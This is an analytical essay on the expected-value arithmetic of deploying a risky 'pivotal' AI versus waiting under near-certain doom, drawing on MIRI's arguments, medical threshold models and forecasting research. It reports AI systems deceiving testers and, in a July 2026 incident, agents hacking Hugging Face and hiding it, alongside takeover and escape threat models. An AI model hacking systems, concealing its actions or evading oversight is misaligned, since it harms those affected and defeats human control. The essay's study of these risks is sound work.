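# Long-Shot AI Deployment Versus Waiting When Doom Seems Nearly Certain: The Expected-Value Arithmetic

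## The argument and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers think humanity will almost certainly not survive the building of AI much smarter than people, at least if companies use anything like today's methods. Someone who agrees may accept a plan to use a risky AI that would normally be unthinkable, such as one with a 96% chance of ending in human extinction. If they put the chance of survival without the plan at 1%, they may see the remaining 4% as a fourfold improvement. On that reasoning, people should use the risky AI now rather than wait.

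Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. On the present course, humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is close to zero.
2. There is a plan for using a powerful AI that would give humanity a chance of a few percent.
3. Nothing else that anyone could do, including holding off for a while, offers a better chance.
4. People should choose whatever gives the best chance.

The argument is easy to state without the claim about alternatives, because "close to zero" sounds as if it covers every future in which the plan is not used. Much of the disagreement is about whether it covers them all.

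### Why some people expect doom by default

Doom here means human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. "By default" means on the present course, if nobody carries out the plan in question. The best-known case for expecting doom by default comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares is now its president.

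Their worry is misaligned AI, meaning AI that works toward goals its makers did not intend. Such a system need not be hostile or faulty. The problem starts with how companies make these systems. Yudkowsky (2026) explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that programmers write a fairly small piece of code, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting system talks like a person. No human decides what the numbers do. Developers can reward the behaviour they see in training, but they cannot tell from it what the system will aim at in a new situation.

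MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will very likely lead to human extinction. It expects progress to continue past the human level to superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and the result would be lethal. The evidence is most concrete for the claim that progress will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started from scratch and could outplay every human after three days, without seeing a single human game. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The claim about wrong goals rests more on reasoning about systems that nobody has yet been able to examine.

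Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that AGI developers cannot cope with this kind of uncertainty as engineers usually do, by failing, learning and trying again. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.) Developers must train a system while it is still too weak to do great harm, and its good behaviour must then carry over to conditions in which it could kill everyone. He calls the first such occasion the "first critical try". Some problems will not appear beforehand. For example, an AI cannot behave well in order to fool its testers until it is clever enough to think of doing so, and Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear even later than this one. He writes that people could manage the task with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks the default outcome is so bad because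 they will have neither.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list several more escapes from the same months in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. These incidents show that AI systems do behave in ways their developers never wanted, including hiding their actions. But people recovered from them, so they are much weaker evidence that the first serious failure would also be the last. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the subject, treats the foundations of the case as still open.

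### Pivotal acts

An AI that merely did no harm would not change the default outcome. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving and spreading, so two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader builds something weak and safe, the others will carry on, just as they would if it built a sponge, which he notes is also safe.

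Yudkowsky concludes that the first group to build a powerful enough AI must use it to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would need. An AI that could find and destroy every such chip would have to work in the open world, probably with technology it had invented itself, and an AI able to do that could also kill everyone. He believes there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts mild enough to be safe but strong enough to stop other developers. If he is right, any AI capable of a pivotal act is also dangerous, which helps explain why estimates of the plan's success are low.

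The word "pivotal" describes what happens if a plan works, not how likely it is to work. A plan with a 4% chance of success can be pivotal, while one certain to slow AI research by 1% would not be.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for changing humanity's course through many smaller acts by many people and institutions rather than a single act. Coordinating them takes more effort, but the process may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. If that is right, there are options besides one desperate deployment and doing nothing.

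### Expected value, and the symbols s and q

The argument compares options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a traveller can buy a fixed train ticket for $40 or a flexible one for $60. There is a 30% chance that her meeting will move, in which case the fixed ticket becomes worthless and she must buy another for $40. The fixed option therefore has an expected cost of 0.7 × $40 + 0.3 × $80 = $52. This is less than $60, so she should buy the fixed ticket. If the chance of the meeting moving were above 50%, she should buy the flexible one.

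She will never pay $52 for any single trip, but her average cost over many trips would be close to that, which is the usual reason for trusting the figure. Humanity takes the risk of deploying AI only once, so that reason doesn't apply.

To carry the method over, give survival the value 1 and doom the value 0. The expected value of an option is then simply the probability that humanity survives if people take it. Two symbols are enough:

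- **s**, the default survival probability, is the chance that humanity survives if nobody carries out the plan.
- **q**, the plan survival probability, is the chance that humanity survives if somebody does, by whatever route. It includes the cases where the plan fails and humanity gets through anyway.

A long shot is a plan whose q is low but may still exceed s. In the opening example, s was 0.01 and q was 0.04.

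The probability s covers every future without the plan, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so a reader can accept it and still not know s, which also depends on whether anyone builds it. Suppose that a worldwide halt has a 10% chance of coming about and lasting, that humanity survives if it does, and that otherwise the chance of survival is 1%. Then s is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%, and the plan with a q of 4% is worse than waiting. Gioino reports that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity does not have another decade at more than 50%, and added, "I don't think it's inevitable." His figure may fall short of near-certainty partly because he is unsure about dates, but evidently also because he hopes people will stop.

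### The risk bar of 2022

The passage that comes closest to the long-shot argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022. He writes that if someone can produce a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people, "I'll take it."

This is a bar for acceptable risk, and it applies only if such a system exists. Yudkowsky set it to correct readers who thought he was demanding mathematical proof of safety or an AI in perfect agreement with human values. He wanted to show how little he was asking for, and he complained that the field was not on course to deliver even that. He did not name a system that met the bar or urge anyone to switch one on.

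The bar also requires much better odds than a long shot offers. An AI that meets it has a better than 50% chance of killing no more than a billion people, and even a higher toll might leave survivors. Setting aside ways of losing the future without mass death, q for such a system is above 50%, so a plan with a q of 4% falls far short of the bar.

The same passage contains a looser standard, a "significant chance" of there being any survivors. Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on it, and someone might argue that the 4% plan meets it. He also guesses there that a team able to get below near-certain death could probably get the risk under 5% "with only slightly more effort". He gives no data for this, and it may be wrong. If it is right, a team that really had a 4% plan would have an excellent reason to keep working a little longer before using it.

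Like the long-shot argument, the passage compares a risk with the alternative. An even chance of a billion deaths is tolerable only to someone who expects everyone to die otherwise. In 2022 Yudkowsky saw little hope in holding back. He wrote that if every powerful developer refrained, this would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

### From a pivotal AI to a global ban

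He and Soares now ask for that complete stop. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution to alignment than in an international agreement, whose difficulties looked obvious. Then its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time declined further, while the public and policymakers proved more receptive to warnings of extinction than it had expected. So in 2023 it began seeking an international halt. MIRI thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed."

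That is a long-shot argument too. It has the same form as the case for deployment (the default is terrible, and this option is slightly less so), but it supports a treaty. The form therefore doesn't favour deployment, and the conclusion depends on which plans people compare and what chances they give them. One reader replied beneath the update that MIRI had written off research too early, because conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did with Einstein, and perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. If that reader is right, extra time for research is worth more than MIRI supposed.

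By 2025 the position had hardened. Yudkowsky and Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward" in *Resources for Chapter 13*, a companion page to their book. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. The first article of MIRI's draft agreement, according to its *Summary*, forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence. Other provisions require monitoring of any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴.

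Yudkowsky and Soares held to this position in 2026. In April, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* called for a law to stop AI short of superintelligence. The specialized chips would be gathered in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, with conventional military force as the last resort against anyone who defied the law. In October, when asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy up the chip supply chain and cut off the supply.

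Yudkowsky's April essay also responds to people who think that belief in doom must justify violence, and his response applies to long shots generally. He asks how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies, and answers that it makes no difference, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. In the terms used here, despair about the default lowers s but does not raise q, so anyone who proposes a desperate deployment still has to show that it would help.

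### What counts as deploying and as waiting

Deploying means setting a powerful AI to work on the plan's task in conditions where failure could bring doom. Releasing an ordinary chatbot does not count. A laboratory experiment might count, even if the developer never decided to deploy, because Yudkowsky's examples of a first critical try include systems that get onto the internet without permission.

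Waiting means not deploying now but keeping the option to deploy later. In the meantime, people can study alignment, test weaker systems, and negotiate a treaty. Even the ban that MIRI wants is a form of waiting, since MIRI wrote in its 2024 update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would have people enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

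The value of s also depends on who is waiting. If one company holds back while its rivals carry on, s is humanity's chance with the rivals in charge. If every government holds back under a treaty that works, s may be far higher. The word "waiting" covers both cases, but an estimate of s for one doesn't apply to the other.

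## The break-even rule and the assumptions behind it

Suppose that humanity either survives or meets doom, and that nothing else matters. Survival has the value V and doom has the value 0. If people carry out the plan, humanity survives with probability q, so deploying is worth

q × V + (1 − q) × 0 = qV.

By the same reasoning, waiting is worth sV. Deploying is better when qV is greater than sV. V cancels, so the rule is to **deploy exactly when q is greater than s**. The break-even point is q = s.

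The rule works the same way however small the two numbers are. A 5% chance of survival is better than a 1% chance for the same reason that 95% is better than 91%. A low q is therefore not a reason to reject a plan without comparing it with s.

Because V cancels, the rule also does not depend on how much is at stake. Trillions of future lives make survival more valuable, but they multiply both sides equally. V matters again only if the plan does some other harm. Suppose that carrying it out would do damage worth K, such as a war over the destruction of the world's AI chips. Deploying is then better when q − s is greater than K/V. If V is vast, K/V is close to zero, and almost any gain in the chance of survival outweighs almost any ordinary harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about when to switch on a superintelligence, explicitly assumes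 that success is so valuable that pleasure and suffering beforehand make no difference.

When there are only two possible outcomes, it matters little that humanity gets one trial and so cannot count on averages. Suppose a prisoner must draw one marble from either of two bags and will live only if it is white. The first bag has five white marbles in a hundred, and the second has one in a hundred. The prisoner should choose the first bag, even though there will be no second draw. A cautious prisoner should make the same choice, because the first bag also gives the smaller chance of death.

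### Why only winning counts

The two-outcome picture is familiar from games. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its advice from the card game Magic. A player who is far enough behind should resist the temptation to limit the damage, and instead work out which cards could still win the game and plan for drawing one of them, however unlikely that is. This makes sense because a narrow defeat in Magic counts the same as a heavy one.

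Sports teams are seldom in quite that position. In the discussion of *Down by 30*, a post about football teams that are far behind, its author says that a regular-season team usually has things to consider besides winning the game. But if the world is ending in about ten years, the author says, those other considerations "pale in comparison".

Yudkowsky does not treat all defeats as equal, though. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately, and adds, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line refers to an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. He values the extra year itself, and something may also save him before it ends. The rule q > s leaves out the value of the extra time, and it includes the chance of a rescue only if the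 estimate of s does.

### Harmless and catastrophic failure

A plan can fail without killing anyone. For example, a team might ask a closely confined AI to solve a problem in alignment, get a useless answer and switch the system off. Humanity would then be roughly where it was before. So the rule needs three probabilities, which add up to 1:

- **a** is the chance that the plan succeeds and humanity survives.
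- **b** is the chance of a harmless failure, which leaves the default chance of survival as it was.
- **c** is the chance of a catastrophic failure, in which the plan itself causes doom.

After a harmless failure, humanity still has its default chance s. The plan survival probability is therefore

q = a + b·s.

Deploying wins when this is greater than s. The condition simplifies in a few steps:

1. Start with a + b·s > s.
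2. Subtract b·s from both sides: a > s(1 − b).
3. Since a, b and c add up to 1, 1 − b equals a + c. So a > s(a + c).
4. Subtract a·s from both sides: a(1 − s) > c·s.
5. Divide both sides by c(1 − s): **a/c > s/(1 − s)**.

The left-hand side is the plan's ratio of successes to catastrophes, and the right-hand side is the odds of survival by default. A 20% chance of survival, for instance, means odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. Deploying is better than waiting if the plan's ratio is higher than the default odds. Step 3 also gives the break-even value of s, which is a/(a + c).

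In step 4, a(1 − s) is the chance that the plan saves a world that was otherwise doomed, and c·s is the chance that it destroys a world that would otherwise have survived. Destroying a world that was doomed anyway doesn't affect the comparison. When s is exactly zero, c·s is zero, and any chance of success justifies any chance of catastrophe. This is why near-certain doom seems to justify such risky plans, and why a small error in s can matter.

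The chance of harmless failure, b, does not appear in the final condition. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that this chance doesn't alter whether trying is better than doing nothing, so long as failure does little harm. A plan with a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of catastrophe has the same break-even point as one with 20% and 80%, because catastrophe is four times as likely as success in both. But b does affect how much a plan improves the chance of survival. If s is 10%, the first plan raises that chance to 10.5%, and the second raises it to 20%.

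### Two plans compared

An all-or-nothing plan with a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of catastrophe has a ratio a/c of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If s is 1%, the default odds are about 0.010, so the plan is better than waiting. If s is 6%, the odds are about 0.064, so waiting is better. The break-even value of s is 5%.

A milder plan has a 1% chance of success, a 95% chance of harmless failure and a 4% chance of catastrophe. Its ratio is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, so it beats waiting whenever s is below 20%. The table gives humanity's chance of survival under each option.

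| Waiting (s) | All-or-nothing plan | Milder plan | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.95% | All-or-nothing plan |
| 4% | 5% | 4.8% | All-or-nothing plan |
| 6% | 5% | 6.7% | Milder plan |
| 10% | 5% | 10.5% | Milder plan |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | Waiting and milder plan tie |
| 30% | 5% | 29.5% | Waiting |

The milder plan has a fifth of the all-or-nothing plan's chance of outright success, but it is more robust because it remains better than waiting over a much wider range of estimates of s. It also does little harm if the estimate is wrong. If s is really 30%, the milder plan lowers humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point, while the all-or-nothing plan lowers it by 25 points. Someone who is confident that s is below about 4.2% should still prefer the all-or-nothing plan.

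In 10,000 worlds like ours, with s at 6%, 600 would survive if everyone waited and 9,400 would not. The all-or-nothing plan saves 5% of the 9,400 (470 worlds) but destroys 95% of the 600 (570 worlds), leaving 500 survivors, 100 fewer than waiting. The milder plan saves 94 worlds and destroys 24, leaving 670 survivors.

The same distinction appears, without the algebra, in the comments on a forum post by Yudkowsky. Lawfare recounts that on April 1, 2022, he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". One reader asked about Hail Mary strategies that people had rejected as too risky. A Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass in American football, usually thrown at the end of a half by a team too far away to try anything else. Yudkowsky replied that he was much more cheerful about strategies "that don't explode when the passes fail" and so don't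 destroy "the timelines that still had hope in them". In the example above, those timelines are the 600 worlds that would have survived. A team that is already behind on the last play risks nothing comparable by throwing a Hail Mary.

The milder plan beats waiting only if its failures are almost completely harmless. Suppose that s is 10%, and that a failed attempt uses up enough money, skilled people or public trust to reduce it to 9%. Then q is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.09, or 9.55%, which is less than 10%, so waiting is better. A drop in s of just over half a percentage point after a failure is enough to eliminate the plan's small advantage. Anyone who proposes such a plan therefore needs to consider what a failed attempt would leave behind, as well as whether it would kill everyone.

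It is also unclear how many milder plans exist. If Yudkowsky is right that any AI capable of a pivotal act could also kill everyone, then c may be high whenever the AI is strong enough to succeed. Harmless failures would come mostly from systems that were too weak for the task or teams that stopped in time. A plan could still have a high b for those reasons, but its supporters couldn't assume that a powerful AI would fail harmlessly.

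### The same rule in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease and the treatment is itself dangerous. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard answer, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. Let P be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the net harm of treating a patient who does not. The doctor should treat when

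P > 1/(1 + B/H).

In the AI case, the disease is doom by default, which has probability 1 − s. In a doomed world, the plan raises the chance of survival from 0 to a, so B is a. In a world that would have survived, it lowers the chance from 1 to 1 − c, so H is c. The rule is then to deploy when 1 − s is greater than c/(a + c), or equivalently, when s is less than a/(a + c).

The threshold varies greatly with the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when they think it is not very probable. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, they want to be nearly 100% certain of the diagnosis. Both plans above are closer to chemotherapy, since the all-or-nothing plan requires a probability of doom above 95% and even the milder one requires more than 80%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal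 Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", but that patient's diagnosis is already certain, whereas the threshold is for cases where the diagnosis is uncertain.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical model works only if the probability of disease and the outcomes of treatment are independent. They discuss patients who have had one blood clot and may have another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence when they find a new clot, but the new clot is also the harm that the drug is meant to prevent, so a careless calculation counts it twice.

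In the AI case, if alignment is easy, humanity is more likely to survive by default and the plan is also more likely to work, so the plan's successes may fall mainly in worlds that would have survived anyway. Suppose again that there are 10,000 worlds and s is 10%, and that the milder plan succeeds in 100 worlds and causes doom in 400. If these are spread evenly, the plan saves 90 doomed worlds and destroys 40 that would have survived. If 80 of the successes instead fall in worlds that would have survived anyway, the plan saves only 20 and still destroys 40, so waiting is better.

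But the catastrophes may also cluster in worlds where alignment is hard and doom was coming regardless. If only 10 of the 400 fall in worlds that would have survived, the plan saves 20 worlds and destroys 10, so it is again the better choice. This dependence therefore doesn't favour either side in general. An advocate needs to estimate how often the plan would succeed where the default fails, and how often it would cause doom where the default succeeds. An overall figure for a or c doesn't provide either estimate.

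### What the rule assumes

The rule q > s follows from six premises. The algebra is sound if they hold, but each of them could be false.

1. *There are only two outcomes.* If some futures are worse than extinction, a plan can raise the chance of survival and still be a bad bet, because it also raises the chance of something worse.
2. *Every survival is equally good.* If some are much better than others, a plan with a higher q may be worse, because it leads to a poorer kind of survival.
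3. *People make one irrevocable choice.* If they can wait now and deploy later, the value of waiting includes that later opportunity, and an s that covers only never deploying is too low.
4. *There is no third option.* If there is one, a plan that beats waiting may still be the wrong choice.
5. *The estimates of s and q rest on the same evidence.* If they don't, the gap between them may reflect a difference between two forecasters rather than between two courses of action.
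6. *The choice itself does not affect s.* If preparing to deploy makes rivals hurry, for example, then people who call off the plan will not get back the s they started with.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adopts the first two premises for simplicity, leaving out s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and the possibility that some successes are much better than others. It drops the third because it aims to find the best date for deployment, and it shows that waiting improves the chance of survival when safety is improving fast enough compared with the background risk. Doctors also allow for waiting. Their threshold formula applies when no further test is available, and if another test could settle the diagnosis, they may do better to order it first.

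Under the first premise, the rule also treats doom that a plan causes exactly like doom that arrives by default, though many people would want to draw a moral distinction between them. Someone who thinks it worse to kill everyone than to fail to save them has three outcomes in mind, and will demand that q exceed s by some margin before accepting the plan. The arithmetic doesn't determine how large the margin should be, but it would matter most for the all-or-nothing plan, which causes doom in 95% of cases. Even a small extra penalty for causing doom could cancel that plan's four-point advantage when s is 1%.

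The two plans provide an easy test of the fourth premise. When s is 1%, the milder plan raises humanity's chance of survival to 1.95%, which makes it the better choice if it is compared only with waiting. But the all-or-nothing plan offers 5%, and a treaty would be better than both plans if its chance were higher than that.

The fifth premise is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a company's engineers give their plan a 5% chance of success, and its chief executive, who has read MIRI's work, puts s at 1%. Deploying looks much better than waiting. But the engineers may think humanity has a 30% chance without the plan, and MIRI's researchers might give the plan one chance in a thousand. Waiting is better on either group's own estimates. Deploying looks better only because the executive combined the pessimists' estimate of s with the optimists' estimate of the plan's success.

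## How small changes in the default estimate reverse the result

The rule q > s compares two small numbers, so a small mistake about either can reverse the result. This section considers only mistakes about s, so the table holds q fixed and varies s for three all-or-nothing plans. Each cell gives the change in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points, if people carry out the plan instead of waiting, with q divided by s in brackets.

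| Waiting (s) | Plan with q = 2% | Plan with q = 5% | Plan with q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1.9 (20) | +4.9 (50) | +9.9 (100) |
| 0.5% | +1.5 (4) | +4.5 (10) | +9.5 (20) |
| 1% | +1 (2) | +4 (5) | +9 (10) |
| 2% | 0 (1) | +3 (2.5) | +8 (5) |
| 4% | −2 (0.5) | +1 (1.25) | +6 (2.5) |
| 6% | −4 (0.33) | −1 (0.83) | +4 (1.67) |
| 10% | −8 (0.2) | −5 (0.5) | 0 (1) |

If the plan's chance of survival (q) is 5% and the default chance (s) is 1%, the plan makes survival five times as likely. If s is 6%, the plan reduces the chance of survival by a sixth. Most people would call doom by default near-certain at both 99% and 94%, but deploying is the better choice in the first case and waiting is better in the second.

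The ratio in brackets can mislead, because it is ten times as large when s is 0.1% as when s is 1%, even though the plan gains only 0.9 percentage points more. For a pessimist who puts s at 1%, the result therefore changes little if the true figure is 0.1% but a great deal if it is 6%.

This also affects anyone who is unsure about s. Suppose a forecaster thinks s is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Her middle guess is 1%, but she should use the average, 3.7%. A plan with a q of 2% is therefore worse than waiting, even though 2% is twice her middle guess.

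### Telling 1% from 6%

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. People can learn to do this well. *Confidence and Accuracy* (Moore et al., 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. But IARPA, the US intelligence agency that chose the questions, avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90% because it considered them too easy. The study is therefore weak evidence that anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 6% chance.

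Testing that ability would take many similar events. Suppose someone gives each of 50 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none happens. If the true chance of each were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.94⁵⁰). Even 50 results would therefore only just separate the two estimates, and we don't have records of 50 civilisations that built superintelligence.

Careful people can disagree by this much and keep disagreeing after long discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*,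 report that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Their records don't settle who is right either, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

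The way a researcher asks the question can matter even more. The tournament's organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. Experts' estimates may shift less, because many had thought about the question before. Even so, Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

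Known biases do not show which way to correct an estimate of s. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. This bias would make the estimate of s too high for someone who expects doom, because survival is then the rare event, but too low for an optimist who gives doom a 5% chance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging probabilities below 1%.

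*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a broader objection. It argues that extinction by AI is so unlike past events that people cannot extrapolate its probability from them, and that they have no adequate theory from which to deduce it. If that is right, nobody has good grounds for preferring an s of 1% to one of 6%, so nobody can use s to show that the long shot is better. This doesn't automatically make waiting better, since people must still choose something.

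### If the pessimistic model is wrong

A pessimist who puts s at 1% usually has a model of why doom is coming, and the 1% is humanity's chance if that model is right. Let m be the credence (degree of belief) that the model is wrong, in which case humanity would probably survive by default. Suppose the chances are as follows.

| | Waiting (s) | Carrying out the plan (q) | Effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
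| The model is right | 1% | 3% | +2 points |
| The model is wrong | 80% | 50% | −30 points |

In the second row, the plan takes a desperate risk with a world that did not need it. The break-even value of m follows in four steps, with all chances in percent:

1. Waiting gives a chance of 1 × (1 − m) + 80m.
2. Deploying gives a chance of 3 × (1 − m) + 50m.
3. Deploying is better when its gain in the first case outweighs its loss in the second: 2 × (1 − m) > 30m.
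4. Rearranging gives **m < 2/(2 + 30)**, which is 6.25%, or one in sixteen.

The break-even credence that the model is wrong equals the gain from deploying if the model is right, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from deploying if it is wrong. Above that credence, waiting has the higher expected value.

| Credence that the model is wrong (m) | Survival if people wait | Survival if they deploy |
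|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 6.25% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 12.4% |

At the break-even point, a pessimist is almost 94% sure of the model. Even so, 5 points of the 5.9% chance of survival from waiting come from the possibility that the model is wrong, so someone who compares 3% with 1% leaves out most of that chance.

### How a flawed argument can outweigh an extreme estimate

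Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out this problem for risks that experts consider tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

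Ord and his co-authors suppose that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than an accident that rare.

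They also point out that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. The two-model calculation uses the same formula, with survival as the unlikely event. If m is only 1.25%, the second term is 0.0125 × 80%, or 1 percentage point, which equals the pessimist's whole estimate of s.

The formula doesn't give a value for m, so Ord and colleagues look for evidence in how often experts make mistakes. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, but it would not by itself bring m to 6.25%. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes, which often don't change a paper's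 conclusion.

An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, or because the theory behind the model is inadequate. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. These errors are better comparisons for the doom argument than arithmetic mistakes are, because that argument concerns systems nobody has yet been able to examine.

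A rough test is to split that argument into steps. MIRI's version has about four, from the claim that progress will not stop at the human level to the claim that the result would be lethal. If humanity would probably survive if any one step were false, keeping m below 6.25% requires an average confidence of about 98.4% in each step, given that the earlier ones hold. That is demanding, but a pessimist might answer that some steps are almost beyond doubt, or that there are other ways to reach the same conclusion. Torres, who is sceptical of the doom case, warns in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that adding details to a scenario may make it more believable even though each detail makes it less probable.

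Finding a flaw in an argument does not prove its conclusion false, either. Ord and colleagues describe a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, so physicists inferred that the machine was safe. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would have been around to observe it. After correcting this flaw, they still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year. Similarly, even if critics refute a published argument for doom, doom might still be coming for other reasons.

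The argument from error also has less force here than in its original setting, because a 1% chance of survival is not so small that the slightest doubt outweighs it. Ord and his co-authors imagine a reader who gives the paper's argument only a 10% chance of being right. That reader should still raise the report's estimate a hundredfold, from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Suppose a pessimist also gives the argument a 10% chance of being right, and would have an m of 10% if it were. Her m is then 1%, and deploying is still better than waiting, at 3.5% against 1.8%.

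### The pessimist's reply

A pessimist can insist that m be a credence someone actually holds, because people often say "of course, I may be wrong" and suggest 10% since it sounds modest. Someone who does hold an m of 10% in the example puts humanity's overall chance of avoiding doom at 8.9%, and so should not also say that doom is 99% certain.

The 99% may already allow for every way of being mistaken. If so, m can be at most 1.25%, because an 80% chance of survival in 1.25% of cases accounts for the entire 1% chance of survival. Adding another allowance for error would count the same doubt twice and make waiting look better than it is. So it matters whether a pessimist's figure is the output of a model or a final judgment.

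The credence m covers only mistakes that leave humanity with a good chance. The physicists behind Castle Bravo were wrong, but they had underestimated how dangerous the bomb was. A theory of AI could likewise be wrong in many respects while doom remained just as likely. A pessimist may reasonably think that surprises with an unfamiliar technology are more often bad than good.

The plan may also do well if humanity would survive because alignment is easy. But if humanity would survive because governments will stop AI development, the plan could destroy a future that would have been safe. The table keeps the gain at 2 points if the pessimist is right, and varies the result if the pessimist is wrong.

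| How the pessimistic model is wrong | Waiting (s) | Plan (q) | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 80% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment is easy | 80% | 75% | 28.6% |
| Governments stop AI development | 80% | 10% | 2.8% |
| The default is better than expected, but still poor | 30% | 20% | 16.7% |

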